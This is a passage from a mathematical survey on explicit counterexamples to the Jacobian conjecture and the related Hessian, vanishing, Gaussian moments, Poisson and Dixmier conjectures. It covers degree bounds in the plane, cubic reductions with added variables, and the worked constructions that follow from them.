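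No change of target coordinates, such as replacing a with a + b², gives F an output that is a coordinate on the source. This follows from a theorem Stepan Orevkov proved in the 1980s, that no Keller map of ℂ² has geometric degree three. If F had such an output, fixing its value would produce a plane Keller map with three preimages over a typical target, contradicting Orevkov's theorem. The same argument applies to every three-variable counterexample of geometric degree three.

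Orevkov's result was not obvious, because in 1971 Vitushkin had constructed a non-polynomial three-sheeted branched covering with much of the topology that a plane counterexample would need.

Geometric degrees two and four are also impossible in the plane, so Gao's three-variable map of geometric degree four cannot be reduced to a plane counterexample either. Migus accordingly finds that a real plane Keller map that misses an open region of targets would need an even geometric degree of at least six. Three-variable maps with more preimages could still give a plane counterexample. For example, if one output of Gallagher's map of geometric degree six were a coordinate after a change of target variables, the plane conjecture would be false. Nobody has found such an output for any of the known maps. Fonollosa describes the preimage of an arbitrary curve or surface under Harish's maps, but leaves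 the search for plane sections to later work.

### What a plane counterexample would have to look like

In two variables, much more is known about the degrees of the polynomials. Let P and Q be the components of a plane Keller map, with degrees m and n that are not both 1. The part of the Jacobian determinant of degree m + n − 2 depends only on the leading parts of P and Q. Since the determinant is constant, this part must be zero, so the two leading parts are powers of a single polynomial, up to constant factors.

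If m divides n, the leading part of Q is therefore a constant times a power of the leading part of P. Subtracting the same multiple of that power of P from Q lowers the degree of Q without changing the determinant. The automorphism

(x + y², y + (x + y²)²)

has components of degrees 2 and 4. Subtracting the square of the first component from the second leaves (x + y², y), and subtracting the square of the new second component from the first leaves (x, y). If one degree always divided the other, every plane Keller map would unravel in this way. Shreeram Abhyankar showed that the plane conjecture is equivalent to this divisibility.

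Magnus's theorem, which van den Essen used to discard x + x²y in the plane, fits this pattern. Magnus proved that P and Q form an automorphism if their degrees have no common factor. If P has prime degree, one can lower the degree of Q until that prime no longer divides it. The two degrees then have no common factor, so P and Q form an automorphism.

Nothing like this holds in three variables, where the first component of F has degree 7, a prime.

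Later work narrowed the possibilities further. Raymond Heitmann showed in 1990 that in any plane counterexample the greatest common divisor of the two degrees is at least 16. Other mathematicians have ruled out all counterexamples up to a certain degree:

| Result | What it says about the plane |
|---|---|
| Moh, 1983 | no counterexample of degree at most 100 |
| Thuy Nguyen, 2025 | no counterexample of degree at most 104 |
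| Guccione, Guccione, Horruitiner and Valqui, 2022 preprint | no counterexample of degree below 108 |

Here the degree of a map is the larger of the degrees of its two components. Moh's proof relied on a computer, and Lih-Chung Wang revised its algorithm in 2005. The 2022 preprint also excludes every pair of degrees up to 124 except the pair 72 and 108. Neither number divides the other, and their greatest common divisor is 36, so the simpler tests don't exclude this pair.

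These bounds rule out a plane counterexample as small as F. A general polynomial of degree 108 in two variables has 5,995 coefficients, while all three components of F together have sixteen terms. But no degree bound can prove the conjecture in two variables, because higher degrees remain open.

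## Cubic counterexamples in more variables, and the other conjectures that fall

Extra variables can also lower the degree of a counterexample. F has degree 7, and the lowest possible degree is 3 because Wang's theorem excludes degree 2. Bass, Connell and Wright showed how to reduce any Keller map to degree 3 by adding variables, and Gao credits A. V. Yagzhev with the same reduction. It was meant to make the conjecture easier to prove, but applied to F it gives a cubic counterexample and helps refute several related conjectures.

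### Trading degree for variables

The method removes one product of polynomials at a time. The third component of F,

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z,

has a single term of degree 4. Write x³z as PQ, with P = x² and Q = xz. Adjoin two identity coordinates s and t, then replace s by s + P and t by t + Q. This gives the map

(x, y, z, s, t) ↦ (a, b, c, s + x², t + xz).

Now add the product of the last two outputs to the third. That product is

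(s + x²)(t + xz) = st + xzs + x²t + x³z,

so x³z cancels and the third output becomes

2x − 3x²y + st + xzs + x²t.

This is cubic, at a cost of two variables.

The determinant is still −2. Replacing s and t is a polynomial automorphism with determinant 1. So is adding the product of two outputs to another output, because subtracting the same product undoes it. By the chain rule, neither step changes the determinant of the whole map.

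The collisions survive too. For any point (x, y, z), set s = −x² and t = −xz. The last two outputs are then zero, so their product adds nothing to the third, and the image is (a, b, c, 0, 0). Alpöge's three points become

(0, 0, −1/4, 0, 0), (1, −3/2, 13/2, −1, −13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2, −1, 13/2),

and all three go to (−1/4, 0, 0, 0, 0). In Gao's sense, the five-variable map is equivalent to F with two identity coordinates adjoined, so its geometric degree is still three.

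The components a and b still have degrees 7 and 6 and need more steps. If P has degree p and Q has degree q, removing PQ creates the terms sQ and tP, of degrees q + 1 and p + 1, and puts P and Q into the new outputs. If p and q are at least 2, all of these have lower degree than PQ, so the process ends. A term of degree 4 takes one step, and terms of degrees 5, 6 and 7 take at most two, three and five steps, respectively.

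The day after Alpöge's post, Long applied this count to a rescaled copy of F in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026). The copy has three terms of degree 4, two each of degrees 5 and 6, and one of degree 7, so the process needs at most 3 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 18 steps. Each step adds two variables, which gives at most 3 + 36 = 39 variables. Long described this count as an upper bound that he had not tried to optimize.

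### A cubic counterexample in twelve variables

In October 2026 de Bondt reduced the number to twelve, mainly by using the same auxiliary outputs several times. He started from the rescaled version of F with determinant 1, whose components are

f₁ = x − 3x²y − x³z,

f₂ = y + 3xz + 24xy² + 12x²yz + 36x²y³ + 12x³y²z,

f₃ = z + 8y² + 6xyz + 28xy³ + 12x²y²z + 24x²y⁴ + 8x³y³z.

The two highest terms of f₃ are 8y³ times 3x²y + x³z, and that factor also appears in f₁ with a minus sign. So f₁, which is already an output, can serve as one factor of the product, and only the other factor needs a new variable. With a single new variable t and the new output t + y³, the third component becomes

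f₃ + 8f₁(t + y³) = z + 8y² + 6xyz + 36xy³ + 12x²y²z + 8xt − 24x²yt − 8x³zt.

Its degree has dropped from 7 to 5. The resulting four-variable counterexample has degree 6, because f₂ still has degree 6. Adding another variable, with the output t′ + y², lowers f₂ to degree 5 in the same way.

The full cubic map has nine new variables t₄, …, t₁₂ and nine new outputs:

- h₄ = t₄ + x²z + 3xy
- h₅ = t₅ + y³
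- h₆ = t₆ + x²
- h₇ = t₇ + xz
- h₈ = t₈ + y²
- h₉ = t₉ + xt₅
- h₁₀ = t₁₀ + xt₈
- h₁₁ = t₁₁ + xt₉
- h₁₂ = t₁₂ + xy + xt₁₀

The first three outputs are

f₁ + h₆h₇,

f₂ + 12f₁h₈ + 12h₄h₁₀ − 12h₇h₁₂,

f₃ + 8f₁h₅ − 12h₄h₈ + 8h₄h₉ + 12h₇h₁₀ − 8h₇h₁₁.

All terms of degree above 3 cancel. In the second output, for instance, 12f₁h₈ cancels 36x²y³ and 12x³y²z but creates −36x²yt₈ and −12x³zt₈. The product 12h₄h₁₀ cancels those two terms and creates 12x²zt₁₀. Then −12h₇h₁₂ cancels that term and 12x²yz, the last term of degree 4.

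Two integer points with the same image are

(0, 1, −8, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and

(−1, 1, 4, −1, −1, −1, 4, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0).

At both points, h₄ to h₁₂ are zero, so only f₁, f₂ and f₃ matter, and the common image is (0, 1, 0, …, 0).

Roy van Rijn found a twelve-variable map before de Bondt, whose first attempt needed fourteen variables. De Bondt then looked for a twelve-variable map without studying van Rijn's and found essentially the same one, with six cubic components. The map above has five cubic components and seven quadratic ones. Having one fewer cubic component saves a variable at the next stage.

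### Homogeneous and cubic-linear versions

Many purposes require a cubic map of a more special form. The standard reduction is to a map X + H, where X is the list of variables and every nonzero component of H is homogeneous of degree 3. Such a map has constant Jacobian determinant only if the Jacobian matrix of H is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero.

De Bondt obtains a nilpotent Jacobian matrix by giving each homogeneous part of degree 3 or more its own variable. For f₁ this means two new variables and the outputs

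x − t₅, t₅ − t₄ − 3x²y and t₄ − x³z.

If the last two are zero, then t₄ = x³z and t₅ = x³z + 3x²y, so the first equals f₁.

To see why the matrix is nilpotent, multiply everything except the identity part by a number λ. The outputs become x − λt₅, t₅ − λt₄ − 3λx²y and t₄ − λx³z. Adding λ times the second and λ² times the third to the first leaves

x − 3λ²x²y − λ³x³z,

which is f₁(λx, λy, λz)/λ. The longer chains for f₂ and f₃ work the same way. The determinant of I + λJH is therefore the determinant of the original three-variable map at a rescaled point, which is 1. A matrix whose determinant stays 1 for every λ in this way is nilpotent.

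A component of degree d needs d − 2 new variables. The degrees here are 7, 6 and 4, so the total is

3 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 14.

One more variable w makes H homogeneous when each term is multiplied by the power of w that raises it to the top degree. This gives a homogeneous counterexample of degree 7 in fifteen variables.

For a cubic map, the same formula adds one variable for each cubic component and one for w. De Bondt's twelve-variable map has five cubic components, so it gives 12 + 5 + 1 = 18 variables. Van Rijn's has six and gives 19. Long used the original construction of Bass, Connell and Wright, which doubles the number of variables before adding w, and so went from 39 variables to 79.

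| Construction | Variables, cubic | Variables, homogeneous cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 39 | 79 |
| de Bondt, first version | 14 | 21 |
| van Rijn | 12 | 19 |
| de Bondt, final version | 12 | 18 |

Stopping the reduction early gives counterexamples of intermediate degree:

| Highest degree | Variables | Variables, homogeneous version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 17 |
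| 3 | 12 | 18 |

These appear to be the smallest published numbers, but de Bondt does not prove that they are the smallest possible.

Ludwik Drużkowski had reduced the general conjecture further, to cubic-linear maps. In these, each output is a variable plus the cube of a linear combination of the variables. Identities such as

6x²y = (x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³

express any homogeneous cubic as a combination of cubes. Under mild conditions that his example satisfies, de Bondt shows that a cubic-linear version needs only as many variables as there are different cubes. Expanding the eighteen-variable map term by term gives 104 cubes. Grouping terms that share factors and reusing cubes lowers the number to 90. On the way there he passed through 91, the number in an April Fools' email of 2006 in which van den Essen told other researchers that de Bondt had found a counterexample in that many variables.

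### The Hessian conjecture

The Hessian matrix of a polynomial V contains its second partial derivatives, so it is the Jacobian matrix of the gradient of V. According to the Hessian conjecture, if the determinant of this matrix is a nonzero constant, the gradient map has a polynomial inverse. This is the Jacobian conjecture restricted to gradient maps. F is not a gradient map, but a gradient map in twice as many variables contains it.

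Take new variables r₁, r₂, r₃ and let

V = r₁a + r₂b + r₃c.

The derivatives of V with respect to r₁, r₂ and r₃ are a, b and c. When r₁ = r₂ = r₃ = 0, the derivatives with respect to x, y and z vanish. The gradient of V therefore has the same value at Alpöge's three points when each is extended by three zeros. The Hessian matrix of V has a zero block for the r variables, so its determinant is −(det JF)² = −4. The Hessian conjecture is therefore false in six variables.

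Guowu Meng and Liang Yang removed one variable in *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*. Since F is linear in z, V has the form zA + B, where A and B do not contain z:

A = r₁u³ + 3r₂xu² − r₃x³,

B = r₁y²u(4 + 3xy) + r₂(y + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)) + r₃(2x − 3x²y).

Their counterexample is

Ψ = A² + 13A + 2B.

The 13 comes from the two posted points with z = 13/2. When the r variables are zero, so is A, and the gradient of Ψ is two zeros followed by 2F(x, y, 13/2). The gradient therefore takes the same value, (0, 0, −1/2, 0, 0), at (1, −3/2, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 3/2, 0, 0, 0). The third posted point has z = −1/4, so this construction does not include it.

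The Hessian determinant of Ψ follows from that of Ψ/2, whose Hessian matrix is M + ggᵀ. Here g is the gradient of A, written as a column, and M is the Hessian matrix of zA + B in the five remaining variables, with z set to A + 13/2 after differentiating. M is a five-by-five matrix with a three-by-three block of zeros, so its determinant is zero. The determinant of M + ggᵀ therefore equals 4, the negative of the six-variable determinant. Doubling the polynomial multiplies the determinant by 2⁵, so the Hessian determinant of Ψ is 128.

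Adding half the square of each new variable extends the example to every higher dimension. De Bondt had earlier proved the Hessian conjecture for up to three variables, so only the four-variable case is open. Proving that case would also prove the plane Jacobian conjecture, because the doubling construction turns any plane counterexample into a four-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture.

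### The vanishing conjecture and its relatives

Wenhua Zhao's vanishing conjecture concerns the Laplace operator Δ, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each variable. The conjecture is that if a polynomial P satisfies Δᵐ(Pᵐ) = 0 for every m ≥ 1, where Δᵐ means applying Δ m times, then Δᵐ(Pᵐ⁺¹) = 0 for all sufficiently large m. This is easy to check for P = (x + iy)², because Δ sends every power of P to zero.

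The gradient is again the link to Keller maps. Zhao showed that, for P without constant or linear terms, the hypothesis holds exactly when the Hessian matrix of P is nilpotent. In that case, the conclusion holds exactly when the maps X − λ∇P have an inverse that is polynomial in both the variables and λ.

De Bondt's maps X + H have the right kind of Jacobian matrix but are not gradient maps. He corrects this by doubling the variables, replacing the n old ones by v₁, …, vₙ and w₁, …, wₙ and setting

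P = the sum of (vⱼ − iwⱼ) · Hⱼ(v + iw) over all j.

This resembles the doubling for the Hessian conjecture, but it needs the combinations with i to match the standard Laplace operator. The 14-variable map gives a counterexample in 28 variables, and the homogeneous 15-variable map gives a homogeneous counterexample in 30. Both have degree 8. Zhao had proved that the Jacobian conjecture in all dimensions is equivalent to the vanishing conjecture for homogeneous polynomials of degree 4. For that degree, de Bondt needs 34 variables, or 36 if P must be homogeneous.

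The Gaussian moments conjecture has a similar form, with averages in place of Δ. Let P be a polynomial with complex coefficients in n independent standard normal random variables, and suppose that Pᵐ has average zero for every m ≥ 1. The conjecture is that, for every polynomial Q, the average of QPᵐ is zero once m is large enough. Harm Derksen, van den Essen and Zhao had proved that if this holds for every n, then so does the Jacobian conjecture, so it must fail for some n. Long followed their proof and found that his 79-variable cubic makes the conjecture fail for n = 158, but he did not produce explicit polynomials P and Q.

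He then gave a much smaller example that does not use Alpöge's map at all. With three independent standard normal variables X, Y and T, let Z = (X + iY)/√2 and W = (X − iY)/√2. The polynomials are

P = (1 + Z)(W − (2 + Z)T²/2) and Q = Z.

For m = 1, the only terms of P with a nonzero average are WZ and −T², whose averages are 1 and −1, so they cancel. In general Pᵐ has average 0 while QPᵐ has average m!, so the conjecture fails for every n ≥ 3. It is true for n = 1 and open for n = 2. The example came from a four-variable one that Long obtained by telling ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asking whether the conjecture discussed here might have a small counterexample. Claude Fable 5 then found the three-variable version.

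Further work on the Gaussian problem led to a counterexample to the Mathieu conjecture for SU(2), published in *Counterexamples to the xz-Conjecture and the Mathieu Conjecture for SU(2)* (2026). The conjecture is a similar statement about averages over the group of two-by-two unitary matrices with determinant 1. Starting from this counterexample, Dvorsky (2026), in *An Explicit Five-Variable Counterexample to the Generalized Vanishing Conjecture*, refuted a version of Zhao's conjecture that allows other differential operators with constant coefficients in place of Δ and any fixed polynomial as the extra factor. Dvorsky's counterexample needs only five variables, but its operator has order three, so it gives no five-variable counterexample for the Laplace operator.

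### The Poisson conjecture

The Poisson conjecture comes from the algebra of classical mechanics. Take n position variables xᵢ and n momentum variables pᵢ, and define the bracket of two polynomials f and g by

{f, g} = the sum of (∂f/∂pᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∂g/∂pᵢ) over all i.

The conjecture states that every polynomial map preserving this bracket has a polynomial inverse. When n = 1, the bracket of two polynomials is their Jacobian determinant, up to sign, so the conjecture is the same as the plane Jacobian conjecture for maps with determinant 1.

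For n = 3, F gives a counterexample directly. The new map applies F to the positions and multiplies the momenta by the inverse transpose of F's Jacobian matrix. The entries of that inverse are polynomials because the determinant is the constant −2. The new map preserves the bracket and still sends Alpöge's three points, taken with zero momenta, to the same point.

The case n = 2 took more work. Long (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Rank-Two Poisson Conjecture*, settled it on July 21, two days after the announcement. Let x and q be the positions, and p and r their momenta. Long substitutes

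z = 3x²p + 2(1 − 3xq)r − 9q² and y = q − xz/3

into c, −a/2 and b, which become three of the four outputs. The choice of y makes the terms with x³z in c cancel, and c simplifies to x(2 − 3xq).

The fourth output must have bracket 1 with x(2 − 3xq). The polynomial

D₀ = (1 + 3xq)p/2 − 3q²r

does, since the bracket is (1 + 3xq)(1 − 3xq) + 9x²q² = 1. But D₀ does not yet have bracket zero with the other two outputs. Long adds a polynomial of 137 terms that corrects this and leaves the first bracket unchanged. The corrected output has 139 terms and degree 23.

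The completed map preserves the bracket but has no inverse, because one of its outputs is x(2 − 3xq), which factors. It also has a fibre of exactly three points, which come from Alpöge's three. One of these points in the fibre is (x, q, p, r) = (0, 0, 1/24, −1/8), where the substitution gives y = 0 and z = −1/4. The map can be extended to further positions and momenta by leaving them unchanged, so the Poisson conjecture is false for every n ≥ 2.

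### The Dixmier conjecture

The corresponding question in quantum mechanics concerns the nth Weyl algebra Aₙ, which consists of differential operators with polynomial coefficients in n variables x₁, …, xₙ. The order of multiplication matters because ∂ᵢ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ, satisfies ∂ᵢxᵢ − xᵢ∂ᵢ = 1. In 1968 Jacques Dixmier asked whether every map from A₁ to itself that preserves sums, products and complex constants is invertible. Others later extended the question to all n.

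F answers it for n = 3. Send the three variables to a, b and c, and send the three derivatives to differentiation with respect to a, b and c, expressed in the coordinates x, y and z. Because the determinant of F is constant, these new operators have polynomial coefficients. For instance, differentiating x with respect to a gives

x³(2 − 3γu).

The new operators satisfy the same relations as the old ones, so this defines a map from A₃ to itself. The map preserves the order of a differential operator, meaning the highest number of derivatives in any of its terms. Multiplication by x has order zero, so if the map sent some operator to it, that operator would be a polynomial, and x would be a polynomial in a, b and c. But a, b and c take the same values at Alpöge's three points, where x is 0, 1 and −1. So no operator maps to multiplication by x, and the map is not invertible. Leaving extra variables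 and derivatives unchanged gives a counterexample for every n ≥ 3.

Long's map does not settle the case n = 2. Modulo a large prime p, any map of A₂ to itself determines a bracket-preserving polynomial map through its action on the pth powers of the four generators. Alexey Kanel-Belov and Timofey Fedorov prove in *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture* that no map of A₂ produces Long's example in this way. No counterexample for n = 2 has been found.

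Alexander Zheglov proposed a proof of the Dixmier conjecture for n = 1 in 2024. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov praise its ideas but say they could not fully follow it, and they treat the case as open. The construction used for F shows that the other remaining case, n = 2, would imply the plane Jacobian conjecture, which would in turn imply the case n = 1.
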